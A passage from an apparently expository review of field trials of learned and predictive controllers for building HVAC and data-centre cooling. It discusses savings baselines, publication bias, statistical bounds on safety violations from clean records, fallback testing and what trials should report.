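*Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025) reviews 73 real deployments, some of which controlled batteries, solar panels or lighting as well as HVAC. Controllers saved 20% to 50% when they replaced fixed schedules or simple rules, but typically under 10% compared with an optimal or centralised predictive controller, which few buildings have. The lower figure therefore doesn't show how much a learned controller would save over well-tuned ordinary rules.

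The same review found that most RL trials lasted days to weeks and covered one or two zones. Khabbazi and colleagues also found little field evidence for RL, but the two reviews include some of the same trials, so their findings aren't independent.

*Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows how a baseline can change. It covers the Lawrence Berkeley controller mentioned earlier, which ran two floors of an office building for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. The 40% saving came from the first tests, which took place in mild autumn weather and compared the controller with poor rules. Those rules ran the fans at nearly constant speed and ignored whether anyone was in the building.

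The building's staff then added occupancy schedules and better fan control. In later tests across all four seasons, the predictive controller still saved 45%. That is surprising if, as Henze and colleagues report, the simpler rules had kept much of the first saving. The later version could also heat or cool the building outside working hours, and it ran on different dates from the baseline. Either difference may have contributed to the 45% saving.

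Neither review can include trials that researchers abandoned or never published. *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* required papers to have at least ten citations, except those from 2025, which probably favours impressive results. In the summary tables of Khabbazi and colleagues, nine of the 104 papers report no experimental savings, and five of those nine give a simulated percentage instead. Some of these tests may have been too short to measure a saving. But the earliest commercial test, in Iowa in 2005, found negligible savings in the experiment and 17% to 27% in simulation, which is a good reason not to substitute simulated savings for measured ones.

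Field evidence is also thin for data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) found that 18 of 28 control studies used only simulation, while five used physical equipment or a working data centre. They classified the studies from the abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

The teams that built BCOOLER, Ibex-RL, the Chinese data-centre policy and the Swiss controllers also evaluated them. Developers know their systems best, and several of these teams reported problems frankly, but developers also decide which days to exclude and when the trial ends. Companies have an even stronger interest in the outcome. At the workshop that Henze and colleagues summarise, the head of QCoefficient, a control company, said the company could consistently cut electricity bills by 30% or more, which is over twice the average cost saving in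 the more reliable commercial tests.

An outside analyst who worked from the raw data and followed a plan fixed in advance would remove much of this doubt. Ali and colleagues partly address it at their hotels, where the baseline model they will use to measure savings takes no signal from the controller.

### What zero violations can establish

Both reviews concentrate on savings, and safety needs different statistics because a good trial may have no violations to count. Suppose each of n independent periods has the same probability p of a violation. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set

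(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n periods without a violation, the upper 95% bound p on the violation rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three.

For the 2,000 hours of cooling in the Chinese data centre, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15% per hour, which is the rate of one violation every four weeks mentioned earlier. For the roughly 80 hours in which the policy controlled every cooling unit, the bound is nearly 4% per hour, or almost one violation a day. The true rates may be far lower, but these trials can't show that.

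Even these bounds assume that the hours are independent, but a room that is safe at 14:00 will probably be safe at 15:00 too, because the load and the weather have hardly changed. If conditions vary only from day to day, the trial contains 83 independent days, and the bound is 3.6% of days, again about 13 a year. If conditions vary only from week to week, the bound is about 12 weeks a year. In these cases, the trial fails to rule out about a dozen bad days or weeks a year, instead of a dozen bad hours.

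Researchers can allow for such correlation by using longer blocks of time as the unit of analysis. Ali and colleagues calculate the uncertainty in their energy totals by resampling seven-day blocks of data instead of single days.

The rule also assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the trial. If only 50 of the 2,000 hours had a heavy cooling load, the bound for those hours is 3/50, or 6%, and another thousand mild hours wouldn't lower it.

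### A safe policy, a working fallback or an easy test

A report of "no violations" is compatible with three different claims:

| Claim | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| The policy was safe | Conditions were demanding, the policy stayed in control, and the building stayed within its limits |
| The fallback worked when needed | The policy or its connection failed at a demanding time, and the fallback kept the building within its limits |
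| No demanding event occurred | The building would have stayed within its limits under almost any controller |

In March 2025, compressor faults left one of the Berkeley office's four rooftop units without cooling and another at half capacity. Some zones overheated under the ordinary control rules. The predictive controller did better by bringing in cool outdoor air all night, but only after the team had entered how much cooling capacity was lost. During an earlier test, operators closed the outdoor-air dampers because of a wildfire. The controller kept planning as if outdoor air were available, and it malfunctioned, so the team added a wildfire mode.

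Zanetti and colleagues present these events as evidence of fault tolerance. The events show that the controller can adapt well once its limits are correct, but in both cases people recognised the problem and changed the limits. A building without people to do this might have had a worse result.

The old controller's record helps show whether an event was demanding, as it did in the Chinese data centre, where the PID controllers also stayed within the limit. Engineers can also simulate the building at the most energy-saving setpoint that the safety envelope allows. If the building would still have stayed within its limits, a policy that ignored those limits would also have passed the test.

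Trials should count fallback activations separately. If the fallback never acted, the trial provides no evidence that it works. If it acted ten times and succeeded each time, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the 3/n approximation is slightly too high for such small numbers). Engineers can also trigger a fallback on purpose, and 60 successful drills without a failure would lower that limit to 5%. Drills on cool days mostly test whether control switches over, so some should take place under a heavy load, with an operator ready to start another chiller.

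### What a trial should report

*Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* recommends reporting how fallbacks behave in trials, as well as energy, comfort and computing time. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend that researchers measure a baseline, test for at least a week and preferably a month, and either control the whole building or account for heat from neighbouring spaces. They also want researchers to report details such as climate and insulation, along with costs, which only 13 of the 104 papers discussed. None of their recommendations covers overrides.

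To separate the three safety claims, a trial should also report:

- the hours each controller was due to run, and the hours it actually ran
- every override, with the proposed command, the replacement, the reason and the time of release
- every automatic handover, with its cause, the readings at that moment and the time the plant took to recover
- how often the safety envelope changed a command, and by how much
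- near misses, such as the time each reading spent within 1°F of its limit, under both the old and the new controller
- separate results for the hottest and busiest hours and for equipment faults
- every change to the policy, the software or the limits during the trial

The reason for an override matters because an operator may override the controller to clean a filter or because the server room is getting warm, and only the second case is evidence about the policy. Near misses are useful because they can reveal a problem before any violation occurs. Two server rooms may both have stayed below a limit of 80°F all summer, but if one never passed 75°F and the other reached 79.5°F on six afternoons, the second came much closer to a violation.

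A low number of overrides can mean that the policy was good or that nobody was watching, so the report should also give the hours when an operator was present. Software can collect most of these items. The main exception is the reason for an override, which operators could choose from a short menu when they enter the new setpoint.
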